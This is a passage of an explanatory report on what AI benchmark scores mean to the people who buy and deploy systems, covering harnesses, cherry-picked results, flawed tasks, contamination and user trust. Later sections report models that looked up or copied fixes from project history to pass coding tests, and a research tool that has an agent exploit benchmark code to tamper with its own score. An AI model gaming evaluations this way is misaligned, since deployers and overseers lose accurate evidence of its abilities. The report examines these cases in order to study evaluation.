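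Koyejo also considers who is harmed when a score is misread. A development team that chases a false improvement loses some time and computing power, a risk it chose to take. When an unready system passes a release test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the testing. Deployers therefore have reason to demand more from a score than developers do during development, even if both have the same information about it.

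On this account, regulators have the hardest job because they need the strongest evidence and have the fewest chances to gather their own. A product team that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing itself. A regulator often has to act after the harm or set a public standard in advance, which companies will try to meet as cheaply as possible. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices, but nobody has built a general one for AI systems that can do many different tasks.

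Koyejo's account fits the interviews well, but it partly comes from them, so it isn't independent support. A person's job also doesn't fix how they read a score. A machine-learning manager in the product group, for example, used benchmarks as a compass, to compare old and new versions of a model. Koyejo himself says that the standard of evidence depends on the purpose, and that the reader's position is only a rough sign of that purpose.

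### Does the order of the models hold up?

If benchmarks are a good guide, the model that scores higher on a test should also do better elsewhere. Koyejo takes his best evidence for this from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. Because so many people had tuned their models to the same test, later models might have improved only on those pictures.

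Recht and colleagues checked by building a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each label. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model, for example, dropped from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results closely:

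new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

This formula gives a model with 80% on the old test 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 75% about 63.1%. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better model's lead grows slightly, from 5 points to about 5.6. If later models had merely adapted to the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk. On CIFAR-10, a second image benchmark, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the leads grew even more.

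The size of the drop depended on how the researchers chose the pictures. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test in one version and 2.1 points higher in another. Models did better on pictures that more workers had picked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that statistical bias in the copying process explained most of the fall. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, so the old scores were less inflated than they had looked. But a score of 83% is still hard to read as an absolute level of accuracy, because apparently minor choices about the test can move it by 14 points.

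The stable order is also less useful to a buyer than it sounds. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%, so the worst were unlikely to overtake the best. Near the top, where a buyer is likely to be looking, the order changed somewhat. The first-place model led the fourth-place model by only 0.4 points on the old test, a gap that is almost no use to a buyer. On the new test both scored 72.2%, and the first-place model fell to third while the fourth-place model rose to first.

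Language models give more reason for doubt. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers prepare a model for the kind of task in a benchmark, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. This isn't contamination, because the model needn't see any of the benchmark's own questions. The three researchers regard the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but some developers do much more of it than others.

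Researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. On GSM8K the models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the largest move was 16.

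Memorised answers probably don't explain this. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the original format, in which the model never sees the answer options side by side. They had a large advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

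Extra practice can also change which developer appears to be ahead. Qwen 1.5, whose training data included practice material of this kind, looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia model families. After all three received the same extra training, none did better than expected from the computing power used to train it. This may be why the order held for ImageNet but not here. Image researchers mostly trained their models on the same pictures, whereas language model developers choose their own training data.

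Wang and Heckel found similar effects in newer models. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks disagreed when they tested the models directly, but agreed much better after every model had been given practice. Versions of one mathematics model with further training for reasoning led the original by 27 points on average, and practice removed almost all of that lead. Some of the 27 points may have come from differences in test set-up, because the scores before practice came from the original papers. Models trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead after practice, so extra training can also produce real improvements.

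Which ranking a buyer should prefer depends on how it plans to use the model. If the insurer wants to use a model as delivered, on work that resembles the benchmark, the developer's extra training is a benefit and the ordinary ranking is the relevant one. If it plans to train the model on thousands of its own claim forms, a rival that scored lower only for lack of practice may be just as good, and could be cheaper. The insurer can find out by training both models on a sample of its forms and testing them on forms that neither has seen.

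## What do deployers rely on when they choose and approve a system?

An insurer would not usually train two rival models on its own claim forms before buying one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had put AI agents into service or on trial, 14 of which used models without further training. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. The researchers also surveyed people who build agents, and their main results cover 86 systems in use or on trial between April and November 2025.

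Most of these teams deploy the model and develop the agent they built on it. The interviewees were software and machine-learning engineers, so the interviews are weak evidence about the managers and procurement staff who approve purchases. Teams whose agents never reached a trial are not in the sample.

The engineers mostly chose a model by running the most powerful ones they could get on their own task and keeping the one that did best. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which outsiders can only rent. Price mattered little to these teams because even an expensive model cost far less than the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. The other three teams used open models, which anyone can download and run, for reasons such as the cost of heavy use or rules against sharing sensitive data.

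Public scores may still have decided which models got a trial, since the engineers needed some way to tell which were the most powerful.

After building their agents, 15 of the 20 teams tested them without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, on monitoring the agent in service, and on A/B tests, in which some users get one version and some get another. Of the other five teams, four assembled a benchmark from old test cases, logs and support tickets, and one wrote its own from scratch with experts. These figures describe how teams test their own agents and don't show how many ignore published scores.

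Only 31 people answered the survey's question about methods, and they could choose more than one. Of these, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a second model as a judge, and 42% used rule-based checks. With so few responses, the margin of error on the 74% figure is about 15 points either way. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people check some of the agent's answers. Experts reviewed the ones where the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

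Much of this checking goes on after launch. At one company the agent suggests a repair to a computer system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some of the interviewed teams let the agent read data but not change it. A team that works like this can approve a system it doesn't trust very much, because it relies on the limits it has placed on the system. That may be sensible, but someone has to do the checking every day, and the team can't tell from a benchmark score how much checking there will be.

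### Vibe checks

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on other companies' models. The interviewees included engineers, designers, data scientists and two people in marketing, and they worked in areas such as legal research, clinical notes and local government services. Most had less support for testing than a large technology company would provide.

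Seventeen of them collected feedback from users, 15 brought in experts such as lawyers, and 13 had tried automated tests. Twelve started with "vibe checks", which meant typing things into the system and seeing how the answers felt. Some of these checks were more careful than the name suggests. A designer working on a creative writing assistant described her result as based on vibes, although she had run the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the answers aloud, and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet.

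Users sometimes noticed things the builders had missed. On a team that made voice controls for cars, the technical staff watched the system do something only loosely related to the request and called it a bug. The user thought it was great and said the system had done what they wanted.

Seven of the 19 mentioned using public benchmarks or leaderboards, mostly to shortlist models to try. None had run a full suite of public tests on a finished product. Like the researchers at Waterloo, some used rankings without trusting them much. One who consulted leaderboards also called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his own work.

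### When a result changes nothing

Even with local evidence, 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

Some results were too vague to act on. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team accepted her criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the whole way the conversation ran. Other results were precise but just as hard to act on, because these products' answers depend on the model, the prompt, the settings and the documents the system retrieves, and a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. A data scientist said he might need a separate set of tests just to find the cause.

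Other teams had never decided what a bad result would mean. One company measured "groundedness", the degree to which a chatbot's answers rest on the customer's own documents. The staff chose this measure partly because they objected to it least. When a researcher there asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would make them withdraw the product.

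Even a home-made score needs an absolute reading, and someone has to decide what counts as good enough.

Results can also come too late to be useful. One participant described findings that arrived late in development, when everyone wanted to launch and promised to deal with the problems afterwards. He thought nobody would ever pay to fix them. The interviewer asked participants about their challenges, which must have drawn out such stories, so 17 of 19 isn't a reliable estimate of how often tests fail to change anything.

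### Is the new version any better?

Deployers make a smaller version of the buying decision whenever a model or prompt changes. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 27 companies that sell AI products whether they felt confident after each change that the new version was better. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence, two reported none, seven reported high confidence, and one said the question didn't apply yet.

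Seven companies (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied on a few "golden samples", model cases that someone inspects by hand. Only three had a structured set of test data and an automated way to run it, while six used A/B test results to guide further work. At 19 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task.

A handful of golden samples is weak evidence of which version of a system is better. Suppose an update raises the share of cases a product handles correctly from 80% to 85%, and the company tries each version on 20 cases. If the results are independent, the better version will score higher only about 58% of the time. The two will tie about 15% of the time, and the better version will score lower about 27% of the time. Comparing the versions case by case would help, but a test this small would still justify only low confidence.

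The survey is also small. All 27 companies had links to one startup accelerator, and 23 of the 50 invited didn't reply. In the reported answers, "low confidence" is described as lacking a reliable way to evaluate, so the survey can't show separately that poor testing causes low confidence, though that is plausible. Lu and colleagues were also promoting their own method for building tests, which a shortage of good tests would help justify.

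Still, their worry about updates has some support elsewhere. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept an old model running alongside its replacement because prompts and tests written for one model can break with a newer one. A newer model may score higher on every public benchmark and still make a product worse until someone rewrites the rest of the product.

Many of the companies in the accelerator survey sell to other businesses. If the insurer buys from one of them, the seller may not know whether this month's version handles claims better than last month's.

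### Do higher scores win customers?

Interviews and surveys depend on what people report about themselves. Usage data show which models customers pay for, though not why. The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and generate.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared model use on OpenRouter with an index that combines eight benchmarks. Customers did not simply follow the scores. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.44 or below, and 90% from models that scored about 0.6 or below.

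Use shifted towards higher-scoring models over the year, from a median score of 0.3 in January. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. People who wanted translations may trust the index and still choose a cheap model because they have found that it translates well enough.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the scores, because higher-scoring models usually differ from their rivals in other ways too.

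Price is the most obvious difference between models, since higher-scoring ones tend to cost more. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use across models. Customers may care more about price than this suggests, because cheap models are often weaker or less well known.

Demirer and colleagues avoided some of this by comparing companies that offer the same model at different prices, so that the score, maker and release date were identical. A 10% lower price went with slightly more than 10% extra use, although the researchers couldn't rule out every other influence. Customers seem to care a good deal about price once they have chosen a model.

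Scores don't fully explain which model deployers choose. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same index score, yet their share of traffic never exceeded about 45% in 2025 and had fallen to 25% by December. The index may miss real differences in ability. Customers may also prefer a familiar brand, better support or a firm they trust with their data.

Brand may have helped Anthropic in April 2025. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that OpenRouter's customers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, that coding tools may have worked better with it, or that people may have stuck with the name. The comparison is less striking because Gemini 2.5 Pro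 had been out for less than three weeks, and for part of that time OpenRouter's customers could get only a free version with a usage cap.

Loyalty to well-known firms has limits. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1. Use of those closed models still grew nearly fortyfold, but use of newcomers' models grew faster.

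The timing of releases makes it even harder to isolate the effect of scores. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year. A launch brings a new score, but also news coverage and sometimes a free trial, and any of these could cause a later jump in use.

A cleaner way to test whether customers act on scores would be to study cases where a model's score changed but the model didn't. The people who maintain a benchmark sometimes find mistakes in it and publish corrected results. If use then shifted towards the models whose scores rose, while prices stayed the same, that would be good evidence that customers do act on scores.

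OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and nearly half of the recent traffic was for programming. These customers can switch models in minutes, but a hospital or bank can't once it has signed a contract, so it may look harder at the evidence before signing. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, which probably has more large companies among its customers, and use there wasn't concentrated on the top-scoring models either. Many business customers had tried several models, but most of those sent more than 90% of their traffic to one. This fits what the engineers told Pan and colleagues, that they test a few models and keep the best.

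### The decision-maker's dilemma

The person who has to approve a system for 5,000 employees often can't learn much from spending a few days trying out three models, as an engineer might. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, say this person faces a "decision-maker's dilemma", in which leaders have to work out what an abstract score means for their own organisation without clear evidence about where the system will help or do harm.

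Schwartz and Waters think the main thing missing is the variety of ways in which people use a system, which they call "user entropy". Employees phrase requests differently, misread answers, find workarounds or quietly stop using the system. Benchmarks deliberately remove this variation, because every model has to get the same tasks. Local pilots keep it, but each organisation runs its pilot differently, so the results are hard to compare or apply elsewhere. Leaders therefore seldom have evidence that is both comparable and relevant.

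They give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", meaning that a system made things up 11% of the time. A leader would need to know what it was 11% of, for which users, and what happened next. Employees who catch the mistakes have to spend time checking, and any mistakes they miss end up in letters to customers. Even an answer that counts as correct can take somebody ten minutes to confirm. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) raises a similar worry, that organisations can't see whether a system creates value or just moves work to another part of the process.

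Schwartz and Waters argue for large shared trials with realistic users as the remedy, and they belong to the forum that plans to run those trials with sponsors' money. They also didn't measure how leaders make decisions. Their account is most convincing for a first purchase, when the organisation has no experience of its own. It fits less well with the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, who could start with a few employees, keep a person in charge of every action and expand slowly.

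Starting small doesn't help much when the consequences take months to appear. One of those teams, whose agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, learned about mistakes only through financial losses and delays to patients' approvals. By then, a manager might already have had to decide whether to expand the service.

### Better evidence, or only impressions?

Some deployers collect their own evidence. Five of the 20 agent teams built their own benchmarks, and nine of the 27 accelerator companies had either automated tests or A/B results that fed back into the product. But seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria, and one interviewee said that some teams launch without evaluating. None of these studies checked whether the deployers who most distrusted public scores also tested the most, so they can't show that distrust leads deployers either to run their own tests or to go without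 them.

The work of building a test set explains some of the informality. Regulated fields have little public test data, and two of the agent teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. A small company may reasonably decide that it can't spare the time for a product that will change again in a few weeks.

Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks. They think that because these products give varied answers to open-ended questions, often with no single right answer, testing them would require human judgement even if metrics improved. They have a point, since none of the automated tests described in these interviews would have detected that the team's chatbot sounded patronizing.

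Nobody can repeat an impression of a system. If a lawyer spends an afternoon with a system and likes it, her company has learned something, but she has to start again when the next model comes out, and she may ask easier questions or be in a better mood. The designer with the spreadsheet also relied on her own taste, but she could run the same prompts on the next model and compare the marks. Writing down the cases takes little effort, and so does deciding in advance which result would stop a launch. Yet only six of the 19 participants described documenting their methods for later use.

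Who does the testing also matters. Ten participants had to push their own organisations for time and money to evaluate anything. One designer at a large company said that the aim early in a project is to make the best possible case for it, and that user studies matter only if they help. A manager may trust such a study more than a developer's benchmark because it comes from colleagues and concerns the company's own work, but those colleagues want the project to go ahead, much as the developer wants to sell its model.

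## What do developers know about a score that deployers cannot see?

A developer can usually read a record of what its model did on each task, and it knows which results it didn't publish. A deployer gets a percentage and perhaps some notes. The missing information could show that the model is better or worse than its score suggests.

### Which harness?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, compares the model's moves with those of human testers. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under the other.

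The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

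OpenAI had learned how much these features matter in July, when its staff were puzzled by the low scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under that harness and 38.3% with both features switched on.

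People who read about Astra's launch probably knew none of this. TNW admitted to publishing a mismatched comparison, which also ran widely elsewhere. It compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored under the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Other developers' models may gain just as much from a different harness. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%, but the vendor Strands Agents claims that its own software for running agents reached 99.95% with the same model. If that is right, a buyer who compares Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% learns very little about which model is better.

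A harness can raise or lower a score, so the right figure for a deployer depends on what it will run. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so 62.7% may understate what those products can do. An insurer that connects Astra to its claims software without these features may get a score closer to the lower figure. OpenAI's public documentation covers the features, but the insurer has to know that they matter before it can ask about them.

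### Which result?

Developers often have several results and publish one. Take the model from earlier that gets 82% of 200 pension questions right, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Suppose its developer makes ten variants that are all equally good, tests each on its own set of 200 questions, and publishes the highest score. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published score will be too high by about

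1.54 × 2.7 ≈ 4.2 points.

The deployer sees a score of roughly 86% and can't tell that the model's true score is 82%. With 27 variants, the error would be about 5.4 points.

In practice the ten variants would usually answer the same questions, which shrinks the effect. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, so it doesn't help one variant beat the rest. If the correlation between the variants' scores is 0.5, the error falls to

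1.54 × 2.7 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 2.9 points.

Variants of one model probably agree more than that, which would make the error smaller again.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into a score much like a chess rating. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The paper found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4.

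Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute to a score. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical entries were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from differences within the margin of error.

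The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own simulation, using identical variants, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes.

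LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers pick better models. It adds that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in after release. This seems right for a site that keeps collecting votes, but on a fixed test that nobody reruns, the effect remains in the published score.

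Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the argument, since several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. But the programmer Simon Willison, who has no such stake, was also disappointed by LMArena's response. He thought it didn't address the main problem, that developers have a strong incentive to game the ranking if they can enter dozens of versions and withdraw all but the best.

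Llama 4 shows that selection can involve more than luck. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different version. In a statement Willison also quoted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version did worse than several older rivals, according to AI News.

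heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "experimental" in the entry's name. A careful reader could have seen that the tested version was unusual, but only Meta could have known how much worse the released version was. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models.

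Developers can also train their models on data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

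Outsiders can sometimes see that a developer had more than one number for the same score. The magazine Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five of the figures had changed, TNW reports. Astra's hallucination rate on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run.

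The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed before publication. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. OpenAI published 99.9%, the best result from six effort settings. The choice made little difference here, since all six scores were above 96%.

### Were the questions sound, and had the model seen them?

SWE-bench gives a model real problem reports from software projects, then tests the code the model writes. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a version with 500 problems that people had checked. Developers cited scores on this version for 18 months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised against using it.

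OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The 59.4% rate isn't representative of the whole benchmark, because faulty problems are more likely to turn up among those that models keep failing. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low.

OpenAI also found contamination, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 and two rivals' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, according to the technology site The Decoder. A developer can search its own training data for test answers, but a deployer can only prompt the model and see whether it recites them, as OpenAI presumably had to do with its rivals' models.

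The two faults can combine. Suppose a test accepts only code that uses a particular name, but the instructions never mention that name. A model that solves the problem itself will probably fail, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass, so passing is better evidence of memorization than of skill.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard and called it a clearer signal of advanced coding ability in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By early July 2026, less than five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI had audited it, judged about 30% of its tasks broken, and withdrawn the recommendation. By then, developers had been able to cite Pro for about ten months. In eight of those months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

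These figures suggest that the broken tasks did more than lower scores. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, memorized the fixes, or found them somewhere. Or some of the tests may have been too lenient.

Faulty tasks are common well beyond coding. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. In one typical fault, the instructions ask for sorted records without specifying the order, but the test accepts only one order. In another, the instructions tell the model to use a program that isn't installed.

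The true share could be higher or lower than 25.7%. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults and fully agreed with 73% of them. If that rate held everywhere, the share would fall to about 19%. But the auditor also misses faults. On one benchmark, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed on their own.

The auditor reported major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks but 41.5% of medical ones, so a hospital has more reason than a mathematician to ask who checked the questions. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The faults on these benchmarks seem to have made models look worse than they were.

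The audit also gives some idea of what a deployer misses without records of the test runs. For several benchmarks, the auditor first read only the tasks and their tests, then repeated the audit with records of what models had done. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with the records had also shown up as major without them. A developer has such records for its own model, while a deployer may see only the score.

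### How did the model get its points?

Run records can also show that a model passed a task without solving the problem itself. Software projects keep a history of their changes, so a model repairing an old bug can sometimes look up the later fix. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, checked for this on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). After Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

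Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the model's original score, or about 55 of 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look them up. It could probably have solved most of those tasks itself. A deployer who sees only the 87.1% can't tell that the model retrieved fixes, and one who hears only about the 63% will think the model much weaker than it is.

Another developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench for IQuest-Coder-V1, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and ask how far such shortcuts could go. They built a tool that directs an AI agent to read a benchmark's code, look for weaknesses, and produce a high score without doing any of the tasks. It got close to a perfect score on nine of the ten benchmarks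 they tried.

The weaknesses were often basic. Some benchmarks left the answers where a model could reach them. Others ran the model in the same environment as the grading software, so it could tamper with its own score. The nine benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, an earlier version of the test on which Astra scored 72.6%. Repairs worked well on some benchmarks. After three rounds, the tool could no longer cheat on OSWorld.

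This audit shows what is possible, but it doesn't show how any developer got its published score. The tool searched for weaknesses, while a model in an ordinary test works on a task and may never find them. Still, a deployer can't tell from a high percentage alone whether a model did the work, and the developer can be sure only if someone has read the records.

### When the best models tie

A benchmark can also stop being useful when the best models all get nearly the same score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this saturation and report high or very high levels of it in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was weak, and larger ones tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private didn't clearly help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private.

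Their measure divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap. If R is this ratio, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the models are nearly tied. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so they treat a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22.

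This choice can change a benchmark's label from high saturation to low. Suppose the first model scores 82% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 78%. The index is then about 0.89, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error for 500 questions, it is about 0.08, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same saturation label. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more secure than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

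Deployers can often spot saturation from a public ranking, and it doesn't push a score up or down. Their main disadvantage is that developers can switch to harder tests of their own. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, for example, is building non-public coding tests. A deployer that sees five models within two points of each other has to find another way to choose between them.

### Which suspicions are well founded?

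Developers don't always know what is wrong with their scores. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified as a human-checked test, then recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which also turned out to be badly flawed. Outsiders found some of the faults first. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied fixes, before OpenAI withdrew its support. A developer may have records that would expose a problem but never read them closely.

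The Waterloo researchers' distrust of sellers is reasonable where a developer can choose which result to publish. But when a developer tests several equally good variants, publishing only the highest score adds just a few points. That can change the order of two models with close scores, but it can't explain Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The problem is more serious when the developer tests a different version from the one it releases, as happened with Llama 4.

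Deployers also have good reason to suspect memorised or copied answers on coding tests built from public software projects. There is less evidence that developers set out to cheat. Benchmark builders introduced several of the faults, which affected competing developers' models too, and models can look up answers without being told to. Deployers who treat every inflated score as proof of dishonesty will therefore sometimes blame the wrong people.

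Published scores can also understate a model's ability when tests are too strict or harnesses are unsuitable, as OpenAI argued about Sol. Subtracting ten points from every score doesn't help, because it leaves the models in the same order, and the errors may differ from one model to the next, as with the reshuffled language-model rankings described earlier.

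## How does a stated accuracy figure change people's expectations?

Even a deployer who suspects that a score is wrong has to form some expectation of how well the system will perform. Researchers have studied how people form such expectations by showing them the same predictions with different stated accuracy figures. Any difference in how people behave must then be due to the figure.

Most participants were lay people doing small paid tasks online, and most models were simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. These experiments are about users, so they give only indirect evidence about the people who buy and approve AI systems.

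### Does any figure raise trust?

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the test had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Workers without help got 51.1% right, about the same as guessing. Those who saw a classifier's answers got 61.9% right, and those who also read that the classifier was about 87% accurate got 74.6% right.

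The stated accuracy of 87% was correct, so workers who always followed the classifier could have expected to score about 87%. People who saw no figure trusted the classifier too little, and seeing the figure brought trust closer to the level the classifier's accuracy justified.

Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same classifier was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Workers followed its answers a little less often as the figure fell, but even those who were told 50% followed them more often than those who saw no figure. Half of the reviews were fake, so a classifier with 50% accuracy would do no better than guessing.

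Explaining the percentage nearly removed this effect. When workers read that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10, they followed the classifier about 10% less than when they saw only the percentage, and Lai and Tan found no detectable difference from the group shown no figure. People may take a percentage mainly as a sign that somebody has tested the system, whereas "5 out of 10" makes the failures easy to picture. Lai and Tan link the result to earlier work in which even doctors struggled to interpret numbers.

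Stating an accuracy figure, whatever its value, may not raise trust, though. In a later experiment on the same task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that neither an accuracy statement nor written guidelines significantly increased trust. A much larger study found that people who read a low figure behaved much like people who saw none.

### When people learn how the model did

In that larger study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see a date again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a guess, saw the model's guess, and could then change their own. Some had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached them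 on 500 other daters and made identical predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment.

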